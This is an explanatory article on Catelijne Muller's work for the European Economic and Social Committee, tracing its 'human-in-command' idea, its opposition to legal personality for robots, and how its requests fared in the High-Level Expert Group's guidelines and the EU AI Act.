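# Catelijne Muller and the EESC's influence on EU artificial intelligence policy

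## What did Catelijne Muller's 2017 opinion for the EESC say?

Catelijne Muller is a Dutch lawyer who works on European policy for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017, when the European Union (EU) had no general law on AI, she wrote an opinion on the subject for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. In it, the committee called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which people should keep control of AI systems and decide if, when and how to use AI at all. Muller later sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, co-founded the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, and wrote the EESC's opinion on the AI Act, the regulation that the EU adopted in 2024.

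### The committee and its rapporteur

The 1957 Treaties of Rome created the EESC, giving economic and social interest groups a formal part in building the common market. It has 329 members, 12 of them from the Netherlands. National governments nominate the members, and the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, appoints them for renewable five-year terms. They sit in three groups: employers, workers, and other civil society organisations, such as those of farmers and consumers.

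The EESC says that the Commission, the Parliament or the Council can ask it for an opinion, and that in some fields the Commission and the Council must. It can also write "own-initiative opinions", which make up about 15% of the roughly 170 opinions and advisory documents it produces each year. Each opinion has a rapporteur, the member who drafts it, usually with the help of a study group, and steers it through the votes. One of six specialised sections debates the draft, the full committee votes by simple majority, and the adopted text is sent to the EU's institutions and published in the Official Journal. The opinions are non-binding, as EuroMed Rights, a network of human rights organisations, notes in its guide *The European Economic and Social Committee*.

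Muller belonged to the Workers' Group. According to *Catelijne Muller*, her profile on the OECD's AI policy site, she holds a Master of Laws and practised law in the Netherlands for over 14 years before turning to European policy. Her legal training shows in the opinion, where the most closely argued paragraph is about liability.

The EESC decided to take up the subject on 22 September 2016. Its section for the single market, production and consumption adopted Muller's draft on 4 May 2017, and the plenary adopted the opinion on 31 May with 159 votes for, 3 against and 14 abstentions. In *Livestream*, a notice on the robotics site Robohub, Perlongo (2017) told readers on the morning of the debate to expect conflicting views, above all on whether robots should have legal personality. If members did clash over that, the text shows little sign of it. The paragraph on legal personality in the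 section's version, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), makes the same argument, step for step, as the one the plenary adopted four weeks later.

### Eleven concerns and the proposals that followed

The adopted opinion, which appears in the Polish edition of the Official Journal as the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), lists eleven areas in which AI raises problems for society:

- ethics
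- safety
- privacy
- transparency and explainability
- work
- education and skills
- inequality and inclusiveness
- laws and regulations
- governance and democracy
- warfare
- superintelligence

Muller expected AI to make roads safer, medicine better and production cleaner, and thought it might even help to end disease and poverty. But she held that these benefits would last only if governments also dealt with the problems, which would require political choices that companies could not make on everyone's behalf.

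Muller proposed an ethical code for the development, deployment and use of AI. She reasoned that AI systems have no values of their own, so people have to supply them, both in the system and in the setting where it operates. The people doing this at the time were mostly young white men, and their cultural and gender biases entered the products, partly through the training data. Muller called it a misconception that data are objective by nature, since they can contain errors and prejudices and are easy to manipulate. The code was meant to ensure that AI systems remained, throughout their operation, compatible with human dignity, integrity, freedom, privacy, cultural and gender diversity, and human rights. Its intended reach is less clear, because the EESC calls in the opinion for one uniform code for the whole world, whereas Muller spoke of a "pan-European ethical code" in the EESC's press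 release *Artificial Intelligence*.

The EESC also wanted standards for verifying, validating and monitoring AI systems, which would give inspectors more to measure than a code of principles does. It pointed to systems that were already behind decisions affecting people's lives in 2017, in policing, mortgage applications and insurance. Many of these systems were hard for their users to understand. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples and have a structure loosely like the brain's, were often opaque even to the people who built them. The standards would therefore cover transparency, comprehensibility and explainability as well as ethical values and safety.

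Muller divided safety into internal and external safety. Internal safety concerns whether a system is robust, well programmed and resistant to hacking. External safety concerns how it behaves in society, including in unforeseen situations and after it has continued learning in use. The EESC demanded that no AI system enter use until it met specific requirements of both kinds, which policymakers, AI and safety specialists, companies and civil society would draw up together. This goes much further than a code of ethics because it would keep products that failed the requirements out of use. Muller compared the idea to Europe's existing norms for food and household appliances. The opinion does not specify whether the maker or someone independent would check that a system met the requirements.

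Muller proposed a European AI infrastructure for two reasons. The first was that, as she wrote, five American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) held the vast majority of AI development and of the data, platforms and expertise behind it. Some of them had published their development platforms as open source, but she did not think this made AI accessible to all. She wanted the EU to build open-source learning environments that respect privacy, places to test systems in real conditions, and high-quality data sets for training. The second reason was that Europe could gain an edge on the world market by selling "responsible European AI systems", as the EESC (2019) put it in a later position paper, under a European certificate and label. The opinion's summary is less cautious about the certificate than its body, where the EESC only recommends looking into the possibility.

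Muller took a middle position on job losses, between forecasts at the time that ranged from 5% of jobs over twenty years to all of them. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and she thought AI was unlikely to take over every task in a given job, though almost everyone would see part of their job automated. She worried at least as much about the quality of the work that would remain. Employers could use AI to track their staff, algorithms already handed out work without human involvement, and a growing group of flexible workers might be left with only small, badly paid tasks. She proposed "complementary" AI, in which people and machines work together and make up for each other's weaknesses. She said workers must take part in developing these systems, which might otherwise be of no use to them or take away their autonomy and their pleasure in the job. This part of the opinion most clearly reflects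 the views of the Workers' Group. On the wider effects on income, the EESC noted several existing ideas, including a tax on AI, an AI dividend, shared ownership of AI systems by workers and employers, and a basic income. It called for research and did not endorse any of them.

The review of EU law that Muller requested could start from an existing list. In June 2016 STOA, the European Parliament's unit for scientific foresight, had identified 39 EU regulations, directives, declarations and communications that might need revision because of robotics and AI, in six areas: transport, dual-use systems (civilian and military), civil liberties, safety, health and energy. The EESC wanted this review done quickly. It also doubted that regional rules would be enough and thought they might even have unwanted effects, so it recommended that the EU lead the way to a single global policy framework. This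 is one of the opinion's more surprising passages in 2026, because the EU has since adopted a regional law of its own.

The EESC also backed the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons. The wording is firmer in the summary than in the body, where the committee says that states should seriously examine and consider such a ban. The committee also asked that the United Nations talks on these weapons cover the use of AI in cyberwarfare.

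Charlotte Stix, then a researcher at Cambridge, credited the opinion with "tangible next steps". In *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, Stix (2021) described it as one of the "inflection points" at which the EU came to think of itself as a leader in ethical AI. The steps are tangible in that a civil servant could start on most of them, but the opinion has no budget or timetable and seldom specifies who should act first.

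### Human-in-command

The term "human-in-command" covers two ideas, and the opinion and the press release stress different ones. The opinion stresses control over the machine. It recommends that AI develop in a responsible, safe and useful way, in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times", as the English press release words it.

Muller told the press that she meant more than technical control, and that people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". Her examples were whether we want AI to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions, and whether we will accept AI that may endanger our safety, privacy or autonomy. A hospital could have perfect technical control of a diagnostic system, with a doctor able to overrule it at any moment, and still not have settled whether patients want a machine to take part in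 the diagnosis.

The recommendation itself does not contain this wider sense, but two other passages come close. In one, the EESC asks for a decision on which choices people may hand over to AI systems and when a human should step in. In the other, it rejects the notion that technology simply happens to us and urges governments, employers and unions to consider which tasks we want people to go on doing. The phrase also appears in the paragraphs on work and education, where it means the autonomy and control that an individual worker keeps on the job. It therefore covers a safety requirement, a right of society to refuse, and a working condition. This range of meanings probably made the phrase easy for many people to support, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a given law fulfils it.

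Muller continued to adapt the idea, tying it to the degree of risk in June 2018, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. She said a human should decide when the risk is high, possibly with a machine's help. In other cases, she said, a machine could decide as long as a human could explain the reasons for the decision, which required a human to be "in command".

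The demand for human control had a precedent in Brussels. In January 2017, four months before the EESC's vote, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times" in its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Muller's formula clearly resembles this. Her distinctive contribution was to add the freedom to decide against using AI and to give the two ideas a short name.

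The opinion does not explain how people are to keep control of a system that continues to learn after its release, or which institution should decide that AI has no place in some line of work. The standards and safety requirements come closest to a means of control. For decisions about use, the opinion proposes public debate and dialogue between employers and unions.

### The dispute over legal personality for robots

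That January report, whose rapporteur was Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, became the basis of a resolution the Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. The best-known passage is half a sentence in paragraph 59, where the European Parliament (2017) asked the Commission to study several possible ways to settle who pays when a robot does damage. They included compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. The last was a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" and compensate for the damage they cause.

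Delvaux's committee was worried that people harmed by a robot that learns might get no compensation, which was a real legal problem. According to the European Parliament's report, the existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a particular human, such as the manufacturer or the user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. Manufacturers are also liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, but the victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience can behave in ways that no one designed or foresaw, so there may be no defect to prove and no careless person to hold liable. An electronic person with its own funds would at least give the victim someone to claim from.

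Delvaux told EU Reporter that a limited "e-personality" for compensation would resemble the legal personality of companies, and that "it is not for tomorrow". In a later interview with Leaders League, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, she said that a robot "is and will remain a machine".

The EESC rejected legal personality for robots and AI in any form. Muller's argument runs as follows:

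1. Liability law prevents harm as well as repairing it. A maker who will have to pay for damage has a reason to build carefully.
2. If the robot bears the liability, the maker no longer does, and the reason for care can disappear.
3. This creates a moral hazard, the temptation to take risks at somebody else's expense, for those who develop AI and for those who use it. The legal form also invites abuse.
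4. The comparison with limited companies fails, because behind a company there is always a natural person who is ultimately liable.
5. Lawyers should therefore first examine whether the existing national and EU rules on liability are adequate, and look for other legal solutions only where they are not.

The first three steps are strong. They do not depend on what robots are like, so a much cleverer robot would not weaken them. The 2019 position paper makes the same point, that legal personality "would hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law".

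The fourth step is the weak one. Limited liability exists so that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested, and the victim of a bankrupt company may well find that no natural person has to pay. The comparison still fails, because people own and direct a company and lose money when it pays damages, so the threat of a claim gives them a reason to change how the company acts. A robot has only the money others have put into its fund, and no claim against it will make it more careful.

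Even so, Muller's argument does not settle the matter against Delvaux, because Delvaux was concerned with compensating victims and Muller with making sure that manufacturers take care. A fund could compensate victims without encouraging care, for instance if careful and careless manufacturers paid the same contribution. Premiums that rose with a manufacturer's accident record would restore some of the incentive. Muller's objection also applies to another option in paragraph 59, which the opinion does not mention. The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who pay into a compensation fund. This would shift risk away from manufacturers without making the robot a legal person.

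The Parliament and the EESC were closer on present responsibility than on the long term. The Parliament's resolution also states that responsibility must, for the time being, rest "with a human and not a robot". But the Parliament wanted to keep electronic personality as a long-term possibility, which the EESC wanted to rule out.

Others soon took the EESC's side, though often for other reasons. In April 2018 an open letter to the Commission attacked the idea. Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reported that 162 experts backed the letter, while *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives 285 signatories. The letter argued in part that machines lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency, a claim Muller's argument does not need. Delvaux replied that the Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and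 had only asked for a study. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson's position is closer to Muller's. In Robohub's *How do we regulate robo morality*, she argued that granting AI ethical status is a moral hazard because it lets people escape their responsibilities.

The EESC repeated its opposition in a later opinion on the Commission's white paper on AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* records that the idea of electronic personality has since lost support in official documents, but scholars still discuss it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could confer personality on AI, that none has to, and that all of them should refrain for now. Because it limits this advice to the present, its position is closer to Delvaux's than to Muller's.

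### Superintelligence and sudden leaps

Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human intelligence, is the last of the eleven areas and gets two paragraphs. Muller reports the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that even general AI, which could do any intellectual task a human can, would mean the end of humanity, because it would then develop faster than people could follow. She mentions that some experts want a "kill switch" or reset button for a system that runs out of control, but she endorses neither. The EESC's own answer is again human-in-command. It calls the discussion of superintelligence important but complains that it overshadows the debate about the AI already in use.

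This judgement was about where attention should go in 2017, and it did not dismiss the long-term risk. In its closing pages, the opinion calls for monitoring "game-changers", developments that would require a quick response. The technical ones are striking or significant leaps in what AI can do, which might be a sign that general AI is near. The social ones include heavy job losses with no new jobs in prospect, dangerous situations and system failures. Policymakers, industry, employers and unions, consumers, NGOs and academics were to update the list together, so that new policy or legislation could come in time.

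Muller did not say how large a leap in AI would count as a warning, who would measure it, or what anyone would have to do once it had happened. The EESC announced that it would shape, centralise and drive the debate about AI.

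## Which EESC positions reached the High-Level Expert Group and its texts?

The EESC got a chance to shape the debate nine months after its vote. On 9 March 2018, three commissioners, Andrus Ansip, Carlos Moedas and Mariya Gabriel, announced that the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, would set up an expert group on AI. According to EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*, Muller said the announcement "fully" took up the EESC's requests. She then joined the group, and "human-in-command" appears in the ethics guidelines it published a year later. Some of the EESC's other positions appear in the group's texts, though there is seldom proof of who put them there.

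### From the call for experts to the first meeting

The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* provided for a group of up to 30 members. The group was to recommend future AI policy, propose ethics guidelines and steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone. Members would receive expenses but no pay. Their texts would not bind the Commission. They would adopt them by consensus or, failing that, by simple majority, and outvoted members could attach their reasons.

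The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April. On 14 June it appointed 52 experts to the High-Level Expert Group from nearly 500 applicants (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The EESC had scheduled its own summit on a European AI strategy for 18 June, before the group's first meeting on 27 June.

Some members of such a group sit in a personal capacity and must act independently. Others represent a single organisation or public body, or an interest shared by several organisations. The High-Level Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists Muller under "ALLAI Netherlands & EESC" without giving her type of membership. It is therefore unclear from the list whether she spoke for the EESC or for herself, which makes it harder to count her work in the group as the committee's influence.

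### Did the Commission take up "almost 100%"?

On 7 June 2018 Muller said the Commission had taken her suggestions into account "almost 100%", Agence Europe reported. The news agency added that her opinion had served as a basis for the April strategy.

The strategy's references offer little support for that. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) cites the 2017 opinion once, in a footnote that also cites the Parliament's resolution on robotics. In the footnoted sentence, the Commission credits the Parliament with "wide-ranging recommendations" and adds that the EESC "has also issued an opinion on the topic". The Commission wanted the ethics guidelines to draw on earlier work by a separate body that advises it, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE).

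Officials can of course use a text without citing it, so it is more useful to compare the requests with what the Commission promised.

| Position in the 2017 opinion | Counterpart in the April 2018 strategy |
|---|---|
| Ethical code for AI | Draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 |
| European AI infrastructure: open-source learning environments, test sites, good data | A platform offering data, computing power and algorithms, and test facilities in several sectors; no promise of open source |
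| Quick review of EU law in six areas | Review of liability and safety rules, with a report by mid-2019 |
| Complementary AI, with workers taking part in development | Research on cooperation between people and AI, retraining, and an invitation to employers and unions to discuss AI |
| Standards for safety, transparency and explainability | Support for safety standards and for research on explainable AI |
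| Monitoring of sudden leaps in AI | Monitoring of AI's uptake and benchmarking of its technical abilities |
| Safety requirements that every AI system must meet before use | No new requirements |
| Exploration of a European certificate | None |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Encouragement of international talks that include military AI; no ban |
| No legal personality for robots | No position |
| Human-in-command | Absent |

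Muller's claim fits the four requests that EU Reporter had listed in March: an ethical code, a European infrastructure, a check of existing laws, and more innovation, especially for the common good. All four are in the strategy, although the legal check is narrower than the EESC wanted. But hardly anyone in Brussels opposed them. The strategy mostly leaves out the positions that would have restricted AI makers, and "about half" would have described the whole list more fairly than "almost 100%". The Commission's silence on legal personality may have suited Muller, since the Parliament had asked the Commission to study the idea.

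One passage in the strategy closely resembles the opinion. Like Muller, the Commission rejects the idea that technology simply happens to us, writing that AI "is not just imposed on society" and that governments should steer the process together with employers, unions and civil society. The resemblance could be a coincidence, but it suggests more strongly than the footnote does that someone in the Commission had read the opinion carefully.

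In its opinion on the strategy, *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, the EESC asked to work with the EU institutions on the analysis of liability and product safety law.

### The group's four texts

The Expert Group's mandate foresaw two main texts, and it ended up writing four:

- The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (April 2019) are voluntary. They contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.
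- The Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (June 2019) contain 33 recommendations to the EU and its member states.
- The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (July 2020) turns the seven requirements into questions with which an organisation can check its own systems. The group had published a first version with the guidelines and revised it after a trial.
- The report on sectoral considerations (July 2020) applies the recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

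The closest match with the EESC's views may be in the second of these texts, where the group urged policymakers not to create legal personality for AI systems or robots. It considered the idea inconsistent with human responsibility and a "significant moral hazard". Moral hazard was also the core of Muller's argument in 2017, but Joanna Bryson had used that argument too, and the signatories of the 2018 open letter had also attacked the idea of legal personality.

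### How "human-in-command" entered the guidelines

In 2017, Muller and the EESC called for people to have control over machines and a say in "if, when and how" to use AI.

The December 2018 draft covers the first half under the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", without using the term "human-in-command". The AI HLEG argues that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance, and that people should intervene earlier or more often when a system has a greater effect on society. It adds that someone who works with an AI system should be free to depart from its recommendation. One of the draft's assessment questions for developers is whether they have planned a "stop button" for systems that learn or decide by themselves.

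All of this concerns systems that someone has already decided to use. The second half of Muller's formula appears elsewhere in the draft, mainly as an individual's right to opt out, withdraw or refuse AI services. The draft goes further only in a footnote, which mentions a right to decide "individually and collectively" how AI systems operate at work. That is close to what the EESC's Workers' Group wanted.

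In the final text of April 2019, the group names three approaches to human oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, as when a bank employee must confirm each refusal of a loan. The group adds that this is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop** means that people can intervene while they design the system, and monitor it once it is running.
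- **Human-in-command** means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. They may decide not to use it at all, or to override one of its decisions.

The final definition therefore contains both halves of the formula, including the "if". But the group gave human-in-command a smaller role. Muller had proposed it as the approach for all AI, whereas in the guidelines it is one of three options, so a company can choose human-on-the-loop instead. The guidelines also refer only to the use of one system in one situation, while Muller was thinking of choices that a society makes about care, work and medicine. An employer could install a program that draws up work schedules, have a manager monitor it, and satisfy this passage without discussing with the staff whether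 they wanted it.

The term entered the text within about three months. The draft is dated 18 December 2018, and the group delivered its revised version in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A public consultation and meetings with representatives of the member states took place in between. The EESC restated the human-in-command approach in its January 2019 position paper.

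Muller is the obvious person to have introduced the term, as she had promoted it for almost two years and was a member of the group. But it could also have come from the unions. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, had made a "human-in-command approach" one of its ten principles for ethical AI in December 2017, and the European Commission cited those principles in its strategy. The European Trade Union Confederation also had a member in the group, Thiébaut Weber. The unions may well have picked up the phrase from the EESC, in which case the committee would have influenced the group indirectly.

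The idea behind the phrase is older and has more sources. The Parliament's legal affairs committee called for human control in January 2017. The Asilomar AI Principles, which many AI researchers signed in early 2017, some months before the EESC's vote, said that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The EGE wrote in March 2018 that people must be able to choose "whether, when and how" to delegate decisions to autonomous systems, which is almost Muller's wording. The guidelines would very probably have required human oversight without the EESC, though perhaps not under this name.

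Other influences on the group are much easier to document. In the draft, the AI HLEG takes its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had surveyed earlier sets of principles, and credits it by name. Luciano Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, who helped write AI4People's framework, also sat in the Expert Group. The EESC appears in the draft only as Muller's affiliation. Even on autonomous weapons, which the EESC had wanted to ban in 2017, the group supports a Parliament resolution of September 2018.

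### The request on hiring and assessing workers

So many people wanted human control that its presence in the guidelines is weak evidence of the EESC's influence. A narrower request from January 2019 is a better test. While the draft was out for consultation, the EESC asked that the guidelines include transparency principles for AI systems that employers use to hire staff and to assess or control their performance. It also asked for safeguards for workers' data, in line with the rules against discrimination.

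Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018) reported in October that the EESC wanted the guidelines to define the relations between people and machines so that people would not become subordinate. Two months later, the High-Level Expert Group defined human autonomy in its draft as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". The group may have been responding to the EESC, though "subordination" is a natural word to choose.

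The draft mentions the unequal power of employers and employees, but its only question about recruitment concerns the diversity of the people who build AI.

The final guidelines contain more about work. The group recommends that organisations inform and consult workers throughout the introduction of an AI system. Its assessment questions cover how tasks are divided between people and machines, and the danger that staff will rely too much on a system. The guidelines still have no specific requirement for recruitment or appraisal, so a company that screens job applicants with AI comes under the same general requirements on transparency and discrimination as any other system. The EESC therefore got more attention for workers but not the principles it had asked for.

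On 30 October 2019, the EESC adopted *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), its response to the communication in which the Commission had endorsed the seven requirements. The rapporteur was Franca Salis-Madinier, and the vote was 198 for and 1 against, with 4 abstentions. The EESC was pleased that the Commission had taken on board "some of the principles originally raised by the EESC", but regretted that it had not yet proposed specific measures on consumer rights, the security of systems and liability.

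That assessment is much less favourable than Muller's "almost 100%" of sixteen months before, and more accurate. The EESC supported the Commission's approach to human oversight and noted that it had taken the same view in earlier opinions. But it repeated that employers must inform and consult workers before introducing AI that affects recruitment or evaluation, which suggests it did not consider the matter settled. Its new complaints were that the Commission paid "scant attention" to the malicious use of AI, and that oversight was unlikely to be enough to establish who was responsible when something went wrong.

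By then the EESC was also borrowing from the group. It proposed a European "trusted-AI" certificate for companies, based partly on the group's assessment list. Its 2017 certification idea had included no criteria that a certifier could use.

### Objections to the group

Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, supported the aims of the guidelines but called the process "misguided from the start". In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, Hidvegi and Daniel Leufer objected that the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society. AlgorithmWatch, one of the few civil society organisations, had stopped being a member in October 2018.

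The Commission later gave its own count of the group's final 50 members in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022), with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. Industry was the largest bloc but not a majority, and it outnumbered civil society by almost four to one. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, replied that the group's texts went well beyond ethics and that the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. This is a good reason to include many companies, but it does not explain why there were so few members from civil society.

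Hidvegi and Leufer also criticised the content of the guidelines, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust but do not address lawfulness beyond a general duty to obey existing rules. Access Now wanted the Commission to map the laws that already applied to AI, close the gaps, and set "red lines" for uses that Europe would not allow.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had been given the task of drawing up such red lines for the group. Their examples included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger reported that industry representatives, among others, then insisted on removing the term, and that the published text mentioned only "critical concerns". He called this "ethics washing", meaning that industry cultivates ethical debates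 to delay or prevent binding laws.

The December draft supports part of this account. In a section on "critical concerns", the AI HLEG admits that its members could not agree on how serious the concerns were. The sharpest dispute was about long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision. The draft does not identify who wanted softer language. Metzinger criticised the guidelines but still considered them the best available in the world. Two months after the guidelines appeared, the AI HLEG recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI, which weakens the suggestion that industry could keep every prohibition out of its texts.

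The position Muller had written for the EESC was closer to the critics than to the guidelines on the need for binding rules. It already included compulsory safety requirements and the legal review that Access Now demanded. The EESC took the same line in October 2019, accepting codes of ethics for some problems but wanting legislation for others, with supervision and penalties for breaking the rules.

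## How much of the EESC's 2021 opinion on the AI Act became law?

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the legislation the EESC wanted, the AI Act. The committee responded in September with an opinion, again by Muller, that asked for a stricter law. The Act adopted in 2024 meets one of the opinion's six most far-reaching requests, partly meets three and leaves out two. The Commission had rejected all six, so the changes came from the Parliament and the Council. Many others had asked both institutions for the same things.

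### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) presents the Act's four levels of risk as a pyramid. The top level consists of a few practices that Article 5 bans. The second is high-risk AI systems, which must meet requirements such as human oversight before companies may sell them. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its use, as it does for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and policing. The third level includes systems such as chatbots, whose makers mainly have to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act sets no requirements for the rest, such as spam filters. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

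### The 2020 opinion on the White Paper

The Commission first outlined this approach in a White Paper in February 2020. Muller was also rapporteur for the EESC's response, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which the plenary adopted on 15 July 2020 with 207 votes for, none against and 6 abstentions.

The Commission wanted to regulate an AI application only if both its sector and its use were high-risk, with a few exceptions. Muller thought this would leave loopholes. In an EESC press release, she gave the example of political advertising on Facebook, which belongs to a low-risk sector but can still influence an election through fake news and deepfakes made with AI. The EESC asked the Commission to describe what makes a use high-risk in any sector. It also asked for a ban on emotion detection at work and for the rules on recruitment to cover AI used to evaluate and dismiss staff. It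 doubted that a single check before sale could guarantee trustworthy AI.

The opinion also contains the EESC's clearest statement that human-in-command includes deciding whether to use AI at all. The EESC found the White Paper slightly "fatalistic" because it seemed to assume that society could only regulate the use of AI and never refuse it. The EESC urged the Commission to always keep open the option of not accepting a given type of AI.

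The Commission's 2021 proposal dropped the double test and put AI for evaluating and dismissing workers on the high-risk list. Both changes were in line with the EESC's position. But the committee had asked for general characteristics rather than a list, and in 2021 it warned that listing disputed practices as high-risk could make them seem normal.

### Six requests and what became of them

The EESC adopted Muller's opinion on the proposed AI Act on 22 September 2021, by 225 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The German version, *KI-Verordnung* (2021), welcomes the Act's aims but asks for changes to almost every part of it. The European Commission replied point by point, over nineteen pages, in a follow-up report, and conceded very little. It was open to clarifying how the Act relates to other laws and would consider giving small organisations better access to expert advice.

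| EESC's request | 2021 proposal | Commission's reply | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban social scoring by private bodies too | Ban for public authorities only | No: public authorities have special power, and their scores can affect a whole population | Article 5 bans it for everyone | Met |
| Ban automated biometric recognition, with few exceptions | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions | No: data protection law already limits it, and some uses are beneficial | Article 5 keeps exceptions for the police but adds several bans | Met in part |
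| Apply all the Ethics Guidelines' requirements to high-risk AI | Binding rules on some of them | No: other laws or voluntary codes cover the rest | Recital 27 names all seven as non-binding principles; a few duties added | Met in small part |
| Third-party conformity assessment for all high-risk AI | Only for certain products and remote biometric identification | Not yet: the outside bodies lack capacity | Article 43 keeps self-assessment for most uses in Annex III | Refused |
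| Complaints and redress mechanism | None | Unnecessary: existing laws provide remedies | Article 85 allows complaints; Article 86 gives a right to an explanation | Met in part |
| Reserve certain decisions for humans | Human oversight only | No: this is a matter for the laws of each sector | Article 14 requires human oversight only | Refused |

### Social scoring and biometrics

The EESC only partly succeeded on social scoring. The adopted ban covers private companies, but only where a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The EESC's press release *AI in Europe* gave scoring people's eligibility for a loan or mortgage as an example of what a wider ban should cover, but the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk AI, which means it is allowed. A bank can still score applicants on their income and debts, though it would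 risk breaking the ban if it marked them down for their behaviour on social media. Muller proposed a similar limit, at the point where the information used is no longer "reasonably relevant or proportionate".

The EESC wanted to ban four uses of biometrics: recognising faces, voices or gait in public and private spaces, recognising behavioural signals, sorting people by traits such as ethnicity or gender, and inferring emotions. It proposed narrow exceptions, such as for access to secure areas and some health purposes.

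The Commission replied that data protection law already prohibited most biometric identification in principle. But Muller had pointed out a year earlier that many systems assess a person's mood or behaviour without identifying anyone, and so may fall outside the legal definition of biometric data. The Commission also argued that emotion recognition could help blind or autistic people, which is a reason for an exception rather than for general permission.

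The adopted Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases, and the use of biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, though not gender. Police may still use live facial recognition in public to find victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They may also use facial recognition to search recordings, under the high-risk rules. The EESC would have banned shops from analysing their customers' emotions, but the Act allows it if the shop tells them and the system meets the high-risk requirements.

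### The Ethics Guidelines in the Act

The Commission called the proposal "deeply rooted" in the work of the Expert Group. The binding requirements for high-risk AI partly follow the group's guidelines. They cover data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with risk management and documentation. Muller found five elements missing: human agency, privacy, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, and social and environmental well-being.

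The Commission answered that the rules on oversight, data and transparency dealt with some of these, and that existing laws protected privacy and prohibited discrimination. This is true, but those laws often place the duty on the organisation using a system, while the EESC wanted manufacturers to deal with the problem before sale. The Commission had a stronger case on well-being, which it had found difficult to assess meaningfully. It is hard to see how an inspector would certify a recruitment program for its effect on society, and the EESC did not suggest a method.

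In 2023 the Parliament tried to turn most of the guidelines' requirements into general principles for all AI. The negotiators moved them to recital 27, part of the preamble, which creates no duties of its own. It lists all seven requirements as non-binding and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The articles require a little more than the proposal did. Makers must take measures against bias in their data, and public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

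### Outside checks and redress

In a third-party conformity assessment, an outside body rather than the maker checks that a system meets the legal requirements. Muller feared that self-assessment would be reduced to a checklist on which companies tick "yes" or "no". The Commission preferred self-assessment combined with strict enforcement after sale, a public database and the power to require outside checks later. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, describe the maker's duty to monitor a system in use as one of the proposal's two main enforcement mechanisms. This duty partly addresses the EESC's 2020 objection to one-off checks, but the maker does the monitoring, as it does the self-assessment.

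Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside check, and their makers can avoid it by fully applying harmonised standards, the technical norms that show how to comply. The Commission was right to worry about capacity, since member states were late in setting up the bodies and authorities needed. But companies that check their own systems still have few agreed standards to check them against, because the standards are late too. According to the European Parliament, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for AI providers, on quality management.

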